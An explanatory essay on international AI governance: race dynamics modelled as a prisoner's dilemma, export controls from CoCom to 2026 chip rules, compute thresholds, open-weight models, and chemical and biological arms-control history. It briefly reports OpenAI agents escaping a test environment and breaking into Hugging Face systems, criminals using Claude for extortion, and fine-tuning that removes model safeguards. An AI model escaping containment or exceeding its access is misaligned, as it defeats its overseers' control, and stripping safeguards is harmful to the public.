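# Can international AI governance balance innovation and security through cooperation between governments and industry?

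## The balance between AI innovation and security, and who has to strike it

International AI governance consists of the laws, agreements, technical standards and company promises through which states and firms try to steer artificial intelligence across borders. Most of it is only a few years old. Governments held the first summit on the safety of advanced AI at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026 with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that most efforts to manage the risks were still voluntary. Private companies build the most capable systems, and both the benefits and the harms of those systems extend beyond the companies' home countries. The question is whether governments and companies can work together internationally to keep development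 fast while keeping people and states secure.

### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems developers build on them. A general-purpose model can write, program and answer questions about chemistry, unlike a model that only recognises faces. Because the frontier moves as the technology advances, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report by Chinese and foreign experts, defines it by capability rather than by a fixed amount of compute, the computing power used to train or run a model.

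Dual-use technology has valuable civilian uses and uses that threaten security. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, trace the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which coined it in the 1990s for technologies that underlie weapons of mass destruction and also have peaceful purposes. Export-control officials still use it in roughly that civilian-or-military sense. Others extend it to any harmful use that the makers did not intend, including fraud and election interference. Boulanin and colleagues concede that this broader definition would also cover a machete or a pick-up truck, but they argue that AI is different because it lowers the skill needed for a sophisticated attack, lets attackers work at much larger scale, and may open new ways of doing harm. As an example of the last, they cite an experiment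 in which researchers used generative AI to design new toxic molecules.

Government-industry cooperation covers any arrangement in which companies and public authorities jointly write, test, check or pay for rules, whether voluntarily or because the law requires it. In May 2026, for instance, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let US officials examine new models before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). A law requiring them to do so would also count as cooperation.

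### What lies on each side

"Innovation" in AI covers several things that people want. One is new capability, meaning models that can do what no earlier model could. Another is wide use, though current use is very uneven. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading systems each week; in some countries over half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. The others are competition, meaning room for new firms to challenge old ones, and scientific and medical benefit. A single rule can affect these goals quite differently. Delaying the next model by six months takes nothing away from a hospital that has yet to adopt the current one. An expensive licence might keep new firms out while barely slowing the leading companies. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites critics with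 this worry, who say government intervention would mainly protect incumbents and their profits.

"Security" also covers several concerns, of which misuse is the best documented. Boulanin and colleagues describe a case that the AI company Anthropic reported in August 2025, in which criminals had its model Claude choose which data to steal, set the ransom and write the threatening notes. The evidence is less direct in biology. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

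Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. In late 2025, many people in the field still thought the extreme version, in which a superintelligent system escapes altogether, was highly implausible. The debate has shifted since, partly because in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident was far from catastrophic, but it was the kind of failure worth worrying about.

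The last security risk is conflict between states. Rivals know that a country that pulls ahead in AI could speed up its research generally and use the results to modernise its arsenal, so the danger can grow even if nobody misuses the technology.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the White House in September 2026, "Trust and innovation are not in conflict." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls this the day's credo. Even if he is right, someone has to decide how much safety is enough, and on poor evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

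### Why neither side can do the work alone

Companies have the models, most of the specialised chips and most of the experts on both. A government that wants to know what an unreleased model can do has to get access from the company, and usually needs the company's help to test it well. Governments' own capacity is limited. The World Internet Conference's experts examined the readiness of 24 countries and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and in checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

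Governments have resources that no company can buy, including information. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* that testers may need classified intelligence, law-enforcement files or data from government sensors to find out whether a model would help an enemy, or to build a defence against it. Testers may even have to combine this material with the company's model, for example by training the model further on it. Because the company may not be allowed to see the secret material and the government does not own the model, the two have to do this work together.

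Governments can also use the law to bind a company's competitors, whereas a careful company cannot make its rivals careful. Boulanin and colleagues held discussions with small and medium-sized firms and commonly heard that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority and that the firms felt far less equipped than big companies to deal with them. They conclude that self-governance will not be enough and that governments have to set minimum standards together, since a standard in one country does little about developers in another.

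Zelikow and colleagues think democratic governments should decide how much danger from AI to accept in return for its benefits. They say that companies "should not grade their own homework", and that testers can measure the danger and describe the benefit but should not make the decision. Societies have accepted dangerous technologies before, keeping steam engines, chemicals and aircraft even though all of them killed people.

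### Two developers and a penalty

A small example shows why the power to bind competitors matters so much. Two equally strong developers each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to be careful (test fully and release later) or to race. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2, because they cut corners and neither gains a lead. If only one races, it gets 4 and the careful one gets 1. The table shows one developer's payoffs, and the same payoffs apply to the other.

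| Developer's choice | If the rival is careful | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 3 | 1 |
| Race, no penalty | 4 | 2 |
| Race, penalty of 2 | 2 | 0 |

Without the penalty, a developer whose rival is careful gets 4 by racing and 3 by taking care. If the rival races, the developer gets 2 by racing and 1 by taking care. Racing is better by one whatever the rival does, so both developers race and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would have got from mutual care. This can happen even if neither is reckless or misinformed. The structure is the prisoner's dilemma. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) states the condition for two identical players as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to race alone (4), R is the reward for mutual care (3), P is the punishment for mutual racing (2), and S is the payoff from being careful alone (1). Any payoffs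 in this order give the same result.

If an authority imposes a penalty of 2 on any developer that races, racing against a careful rival yields 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 from being careful. Racing against a racing rival yields 2 − 2 = 0, less than the 1 from being careful. Both developers therefore choose care, and each gets 3 instead of the 2 it would get without the penalty, which neither incurs. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a rule requiring care even if it would not be careful on its own.

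The size of the penalty matters. Racing has an advantage of 1, so any penalty above 1 is enough to deter it if the authority catches every developer that races. If the authority catches only half of them, a penalty of 2 averages 1, which only equals the advantage of racing, so care is no longer the better choice. A promise with no penalty leaves the payoffs of 4 and 2 unchanged.

### What the example hides

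More than two developers are building frontier AI, and a race becomes more dangerous as competitors are added. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each lab keeps the whole gain from arriving sooner but counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. In the central scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. These figures deserve little weight as forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's worked scenario. The model is more useful for comparing policies. When one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part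 of the way, and the industry gets only part of the risk reduction that the same rule would bring if it bound every lab.

The example also assumes that both developers know how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh show that this assumption matters a great deal. In their model, two profit-seeking firms choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. Whenever capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the danger is low, racing is the only stable pattern of the kind they mainly study. When it is high, the only stable pattern is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. At intermediate levels of danger, either can happen.

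An in-between case arises if the danger cuts the table's payoff for racing against a careful rival from 4 to 2.5. Care is then the best reply to care (3 against 2.5), but racing is still the best reply to racing (2 against 1). Game theorists call this an assurance game. A penalty would still work, but good evidence that the other side is being careful might be enough. Dasdan considers the prisoner's dilemma a plausible description of AI, but acknowledges formal work in which it holds for only part of the range of assumptions and an assurance game holds elsewhere. Secrecy makes assurance harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the longer a firm can hide new capabilities before releasing them, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to cheat.

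AI developers are also not equally strong, though it is convenient to assume they are. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of players choose repeatedly between a safe step forward and an unsafe step 1.5 times as long, with a prize for whoever finished ahead. Falling behind drove players to choose the unsafe step. If that carries over to companies, which is very uncertain for a laboratory game, the firm in second place is the one to watch for unsafe development.

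Perhaps the most awkward omission is a rival the rule doesn't cover. If the penalty of 2 applies to only one developer, that developer stays careful, because racing would now earn it 0 or 2, while being careful earns it 1 or 3. The other developer races and gets 4. The regulated developer gets 1, which is worse than the 2 it got without a rule. Any country that regulates only its own companies risks this outcome. Vinh Nguyen, a former AI chief at the US National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* that however much American labs slow down, businesses will go on adopting open-weight models, mostly Chinese, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

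Finally, the table leaves out the public. Its 3s and 4s are the developers' payoffs, and Gan's common rule likewise maximises what the labs get, without counting customers or anyone else who would suffer in a catastrophe. An agreement among companies can therefore end a race without striking the balance that the public would choose. Two developers could agree on a pace that suits them both but is too fast for other people's safety, or too slow for patients waiting for a drug.

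### The actors in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest publicly available models. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train frontier models, and Nvidia designs the chips that much of the industry depends on. Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek lead in open-weight models. The six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (President Trump's preferred name for AI) on 29 September 2026. They promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

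The US government favours letting the industry police itself. Its testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House has shared its model-vetting framework with selected companies but not with the public. China's government presents itself as the champion of international cooperation. President Xi Jinping told a Shanghai conference in July 2026 that AI should be a symphony, not one country's solo performance, according to *From solo to symphony* (2026) in the state-run China Today. The two governments began a dialogue on AI in the autumn. The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act. Britain runs the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models and provides the secretariat for Bengio and colleagues' report.

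The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a forum open to all states. However, the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) observes that governments and companies still disagree about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them. Independent evaluators outside government, such as METR and Apollo Research, test models, and in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to what their own employees have.

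### The main answers

The White House says that companies should police themselves and that slowing down would give China an advantage. Nguyen wants enforceable standards and independent oversight, with Congress authorising a self-regulatory body for the industry. Zelikow and colleagues propose a partnership between companies and a coalition of allied governments. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise argues that racing is against the racer's own interest. Some sceptics of cooperation expect the big companies to write the rules for their own benefit, while others want the United States to reject any new global body. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid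 progress towards global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Some people, including campaigners who want to halt the race outright, think no balance is possible.

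## Deciding which AI systems and exports to control

Any company, parliament or group of states that writes rules for AI has to say what the rules apply to. Governments have faced this problem with dual-use goods since the start of the Cold War. Their main tool has been the export control, a law that requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad.

### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

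In 1949 the United States and its Western European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. It grew to 17 members, including Japan and Australia. They agreed on lists of munitions, nuclear items and industrial goods such as computers and machine tools. Exporters applied to their own governments, but any other member could veto a sale of the most sensitive goods. CoCom was not based on a treaty and could not punish anyone. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway used false export papers to sell the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. The sale became known only years later.

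CoCom closed in 1994, after the bloc it was aimed at had collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Members keep one list of munitions and another of dual-use goods and technologies, and change either only by consensus. Each government writes the lists into its own law and decides for itself which licences to grant. Members tell each other about certain sales and refusals but, unlike CoCom members, cannot veto each other's exports.

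The consensus rule lets any member block an update, and Russia has had good reason to do so since it invaded Ukraine. In 2024 the United States and several allies began adopting matching controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. *Double-edged tech*, a brief from the Centre for Future Generations that same year, found that the arrangement's lists did not explicitly cover advanced AI models or the computing resources used to train them. The arrangement also excludes software that is "generally available to the public", which matters a great deal for models that anyone can download.

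### The intrusion-software dispute

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members tried to stop companies selling spyware to repressive governments. Researchers had found commercial spyware on the devices of activists in Bahrain and elsewhere, and the members wanted to require a licence to export such products. They defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protections. The software also had to either extract or change data, or alter a program's normal execution path so that it runs instructions from outside.

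The members listed the products that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the "technology", meaning the know-how, for developing it. They did not list intrusion software itself, because anyone who crossed a border with an infected phone would then have counted as an exporter.

The European Union adopted the new entries at the end of 2014 without much trouble. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, published a draft rule in May 2015 and asked for comments. The draft required a licence for every destination except Canada. BIS received about 260 comments, nearly all critical. Google said it would need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands.

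Critics objected that the definition also covered the work of defenders. A researcher who finds a security flaw usually writes a short program to prove it, and that program alters the execution path of the flawed software, as the definition describes. To explain the flaw to a manufacturer abroad, the researcher has to send the know-how for exploiting it. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own networks, use much the same tools as criminals. US law also treats sharing controlled technical information with a foreign colleague in the same office as an export, so a company with engineers of several nationalities might have needed a licence to discuss an attack on itself. Getting one can take weeks, but defenders often have only hours to respond.

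BIS dropped the draft, and in 2016 the US government returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate, with security practitioners advising its delegation. That year's meeting changed little. In December 2017 the members replaced the wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software with "command and control", which describes the work of attackers but generally not of virus analysts. They also exempted know-how exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident, and tools that only install updates with the owner's permission. The United States put its version into force in March 2022, more than eight years after the original listing.

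The drafters of the 2013 definition had commercial spyware in mind. Security companies knew from practice that attack and defence use the same techniques and differ in permission and purpose, which the definition left out. Some of these companies also wanted to avoid the cost of licences, but anyone could check their objections against the text of the rule, and independent researchers with no commercial interest raised the same ones. A careless AI rule could have the same flaw. For example, people who test whether a model will help make a pathogen and people who want to make one both need prompts that get past the model's safeguards.

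### What a rule for AI could apply to

Chips are the most obvious candidate for control. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds that effective controls have tended to concentrate on physical assets because knowledge is much harder to govern. AI chips are physical, expensive and made by very few companies, and inspectors could count them to verify an agreement. A chip is harmless by itself, though, and the Centre for Future Generations points out that several American universities hold 100 to 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips for ordinary research. The Centre would prefer to monitor large accumulations of chips and how their owners use them, but chips in 2024 had no mechanism for this.

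A rule can apply only to training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power. This exempts hospitals that use a model and start-ups that adapt one, and it lets developers know before they start training whether the rule will cover them. The weakness is that the computing power used to train a model does not measure how dangerous the model is.

People worry about dangerous capabilities, so a rule based on them would miss fewer risky models and burden fewer harmless ones. But someone has to measure those capabilities, usually after the developer has trained the model, and tests can overlook abilities that users discover later.

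Restricting how AI is used interferes least with its development. Making nerve gas, for example, is illegal regardless of what software the maker uses, and a ban on particular uses doesn't restrict the general-purpose model itself. But such a ban only helps if the authorities can find the user, and it doesn't address a system that escapes its developer's control.

The last option is to control customers, which export officials have long done by listing companies that may not buy. Listed companies can get around this by buying through subsidiaries. In September 2025, BIS issued its "Affiliates Rule", which extended the restrictions to firms that listed companies own by half or more. Six weeks later it suspended the rule until 9 November 2026. According to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025), the suspension followed trade talks in which China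 agreed to suspend restrictions on rare earths. Governments can trade away customer lists more easily than a technical standard, so the lists are useful in diplomacy but less dependable as a safeguard.

### Compute thresholds and how they age

The main frontier AI laws use the amount of computation in training to decide which models to cover. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) gives two European thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which brings the heaviest duties, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's guidelines use 10^23 as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above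 $500 million.

A common estimate of training compute is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the word fragments that it reads. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens,

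6 × (2 × 10^11) × (10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25.

This model is just over the European line and at about an eighth of the Californian one.

A very good model can fall below both thresholds. DeepSeek's V3, the basis of the R1 model that startled American investors in January 2025, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same formula, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold.

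Thresholds also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Their data covered 2012 to 2023, so the current rate may well be different. At the estimated rate, a developer could match the 200-billion-parameter model eight months later with 6 × 10^24 operations, and the EU would not presume that the new model posed systemic risk. The table shows how much compute it would take to match a model that originally needed 10^25 operations.

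| Halving time | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^23 | 6.8 × 10^22 |
| 8 months | 3.5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| 14 months | 5.5 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |

Even at the slowest rate, the compute required falls by more than two-thirds in two years. If it has halved every eight months since the AI Act became law in August 2024, a developer in December 2026 could use about 9 × 10^23 operations to match a model that was exactly at the Act's compute threshold in 2024.

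Whether legislators should keep lowering the compute threshold depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to cover only the few leading developers has to rise as training runs grow, or it will also cover many smaller firms, but it has to fall if the aim is to catch every model that can give serious help with a biological weapon, so one threshold can't serve both purposes. The EU partly avoids this problem because the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including its capabilities and number of users, while a developer above it can argue that its model is not dangerous. The threshold then serves to select models for closer examination, which seems to be about as much as it can do, and regulators use tests to decide what happens to those models.

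### Chip export controls in late 2026

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The rule covered chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with slower connections but most of the original speed. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. A year after the first rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted both chips, with the stated aim of further limiting China's access to technology for modernising its military.

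President Trump's administration then relaxed the policy for one class of chip. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, officials review applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. The chip's total processing performance (TPP, its speed multiplied by the bit length of its operations) must be below 21,000, and the H200's is about 15,800. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers, and must not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The government also collects a 25% tariff on the sales, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's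 exit* (2026).

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed requests to sell 3.4 million chips to China and approvals for more than 879,000. Some approvals were for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said that the head of BIS had pressed staff to speed up approvals. Far fewer chips may have arrived, since the records are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it had stopped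 shipping them but gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The same week, the government tightened the rules on renting access to chips. A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may be able to use one over the internet in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. BIS (2026) says its new rule is meant to stop companies from using such arrangements to get round the limits on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going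 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned customers.

Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s. If each chip runs at 40% of its theoretical speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second, together they perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. The training run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations would then take around 15 months. So Chinese companies can still rent enough computing power for ordinary business use and small models, but the limit would seriously slow a developer trying to keep up with the frontier. BIS put the rule into force at once and will take comments until 19 January 2027, whereas in 2015 it asked for comments before acting. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

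It is hard to say whether the controls have slowed Chinese developers. As Gomes argues, DeepSeek's R1 shows that export controls alone cannot prevent highly capable models, but it doesn't show that the controls had no effect. DeepSeek had bought its H800 chips legally, and its founder said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money. Gomes also cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%. Controls probably explain part of this gap, but American companies have also spent far more, and nobody knows what China would have built without the controls. Smuggling has offset some of the controls' effect. US prosecutors broke up one network that had moved at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips in about eight months.

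The effect on American firms is easier to see, at least for now. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter in which it made those $2.4 billion of sales, so licensed sales to China contributed about 2%. Total revenue had doubled in a year. When customers elsewhere want more chips than Nvidia can make, losing China costs it little. Jensen Huang, who ran the company until he resigned in November, was making a longer-term argument when he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". On this view, a protected home market gives Chinese chipmakers the customers and practice they need to catch up. We can't judge from Nvidia's current revenue whether he is right. Other companies bear costs too. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must now investigate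 who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

### Open-weight models

Controls on chips and training runs restrict developers. But once a developer publishes the parameters of an open-weight model, it can't recall the model, repair a safeguard or see who is using it.

Gomes cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that the safeguards can be removed in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 200-billion-parameter model, that threshold is 4 × 10^24 operations. Training on fifty examples of a thousand tokens each would take about 6 × 10^16 operations, less than a sixty-millionth of the threshold. Any compute threshold low enough to cover this would also cover student projects, so a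 government that wants to prevent the removal of safeguards has to act before the developer publishes the model.

US export law has mostly not covered published models. A January 2025 rule controlled the parameters of only the most advanced closed models, starting at 10^26 training operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The new administration never enforced it. The November 2026 rule removed that listing, although in June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two of its models.

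Gomes makes one of the fuller cases against restricting published models. Most countries can't train a frontier model. Only 39 host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have regions that offer AI chips. With a published model, a university or ministry elsewhere can run AI on its own machines, adapt it to local needs and keep its data at home. Gomes argues that if governments restrict such models, people will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and other routes that regulators can't see. Gomes adds that closed models are also vulnerable. In one experiment, researchers undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples for less than $0.20.

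The argument about access is strong, but the one about closed models is weaker because a company that hosts a model can inspect what customers train it on, fix vulnerabilities and close accounts. The evidence that restrictions lead people to use AI covertly is also indirect. For example, 69% of organisations in one survey knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited public AI tools, but this is weak evidence of what would happen if a government restricted published models.

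Gomes instead proposes leaving the models open and building checks into the hardware, so that chips would record large workloads and limit unapproved ones. This might work for big data centres if chipmakers adopted it. It would do little about the small models that people already run on ordinary laptops.

Opponents of restriction sometimes point to encryption. The US government treated strong encryption as a munition in the early 1990s, but the software spread around the world anyway, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the controls. Vermeer advises caution about using encryption as a model for AI that is easy to obtain but very dangerous. Governments would also have far fewer developers to persuade, because only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, whereas a competent programmer could write encryption software from a textbook.

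The value of withholding a model's weights depends largely on whether an equally capable model can already be downloaded. If one can, withholding another protects almost nobody and deprives the people who would have run it. If none can, and tests with the safeguards removed show that the model would give real help to someone making a biological weapon, there is a good case for withholding it. Even a few months' delay would give defenders time to prepare. But the first open-weight model with that capability could easily be Chinese, and an American restriction would not apply to it.

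## Writing rules together with the companies that must follow them

Employees of the companies a rule will bind are often the people best able to tell a government that the draft won't work. Security firms gave this warning about the intrusion-software rule in 2015, and they were largely right. But companies also want to keep costs low and protect their secrets, so officials have to work out how much of the advice is expertise and how much is self-interest. Companies responded differently in two sets of arms-control talks in Geneva. Chemical manufacturers helped write an inspection treaty and then supported it. A decade later, American drug companies opposed part of an inspection protocol for biological weapons, and the United States rejected the whole protocol.

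### How chemical manufacturers came to support a treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Nearly all the ingredients of these weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent in ballpoint-pen ink that can be turned into mustard agent in a single step. The negotiators therefore needed a way to check commercial plants, which earlier arms treaties had mostly not covered.

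American chemical companies had not always wanted such a treaty. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress, companies that had made poison gas lobbied successfully against Senate ratification of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans its use. Public anger over napalm and Agent Orange in Vietnam persuaded the industry that military work could ruin its reputation. In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), whose members owned more than 90% of American production capacity, began to support a global ban. The members no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would cost them no sales. The association also wanted to help shape the treaty rather than wait and risk a bad one, and it knew that opposing a ban on poison gas would look bad.

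In September 1989 the Australian government hosted about 400 delegates in Canberra, including diplomats from more than 60 countries and representatives of companies that made roughly 95% of the world's chemicals. Manufacturers had until then disagreed about inspections, and trade secrets were a central worry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*. Developing countries were the last to agree because they feared that a ban on chemical weapons would hold back their economies. Trade associations from the United States, Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia pledged to work with governments for a ban. Australia's chief industry delegate said the world's chemical industry had never before made a joint statement.

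The pledge probably mattered less than the work that followed it. After Canberra, an industry forum met regularly in Geneva and advised the diplomats as they wrote the text, especially on procedures for inspecting commercial plants. Will Carpenter, who led the CMA's working group, said it had managed to "bring the diplomats to reality". Governments also held practice inspections before they settled the rules. Australia reported on a trial in its chemical industry in 1986, and United Nations records from early 1991 list two joint exercises by Germany and Britain and another by New Zealand. The trials prepared governments for their future duties and showed where the draft needed improving.

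Chemical companies also helped draft the confidentiality rules, which provide for managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. As *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000) describes the rules, the inspectors negotiate with the host government over what they will see. The host may protect whatever it considers confidential, but it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions another way.

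In June 1991, the CMA and its foreign counterparts asked for more inspections than the diplomats had planned. The draft treaty covered plants that made listed dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. The associations proposed random inspections of all plants worldwide that could make chemical weapons or their ingredients. This would have made it harder for a government to hide a weapons programme in an ordinary factory, and it would have spread the burden of inspections to the Western companies' competitors. The negotiators widened the treaty's coverage, but by less than the industry had proposed. The US government liked the proposal at first but later helped to narrow it because it did not want routine inspections at some sensitive military sites.

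The industry's support for the Chemical Weapons Convention was conditional. Companies still feared industrial espionage and expected compliance to cost more than officials said. But American chemical makers had a commercial reason to want the United States to join, because the convention restricts exports of some chemicals to non-members and their net exports were about $16 billion in 1992. The industry has also resisted expansion since then, and its international council, the ICCA, argues that the treaty's inspection organisation should tie its work on chemical safety and security more clearly to the convention.

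### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no system for checking compliance. After revelations about secret Soviet and Iraqi programmes, its members began negotiating a protocol in 1995 to add one. The compromise text of 2001 had four main parts, according to the NTI, a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction. Governments would declare the facilities that were easiest to divert to weapons work. They would answer questions about these declarations, if necessary by allowing a visit. Inspectors would make "transparency visits" to declared facilities chosen at random. Finally, a member that suspected a violation could ask for a challenge investigation.

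The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the drug companies' trade association, accepted declarations and challenge investigations but opposed visits that did not arise from an accusation. Klotz and colleagues, who included people from both PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists, reported in 2000 that the industry thought these visits were not worth the risk to its secrets and reputation. A biotechnology company's main asset can be a single strain of bacteria, and the drafters of a 1999 bill in Congress warned that losing one during an inspection could cost billions of dollars. The industry also remembered a Russian team's 1994 visit to a Pfizer plant in Indiana under a separate agreement, which the State Department had handled poorly.

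Some of the industry's objections were about whether the visits would work. Industry officials told Seachrist, a reporter for the trade publication BioWorld, that a cheat with advance notice could flush the equipment with bleach. They also complained that some proposals would have made companies declare their exact number of fermenters, which can change daily.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other members that the United States would not support the draft protocol, even with changes. USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives his reasons in full. He argued that almost any laboratory of reasonable size can do weapons work, and that the United States alone had thousands of potentially relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands. Governments would therefore declare an almost random selection of sites, inspectors would visit a random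 sample of those, and most visits would be in countries unlikely to be cheating. Mahley also said that the protocol would endanger company secrets and American biodefence research, and he objected to other countries' attempts to use it against Western export controls.

### How far industry explains the difference

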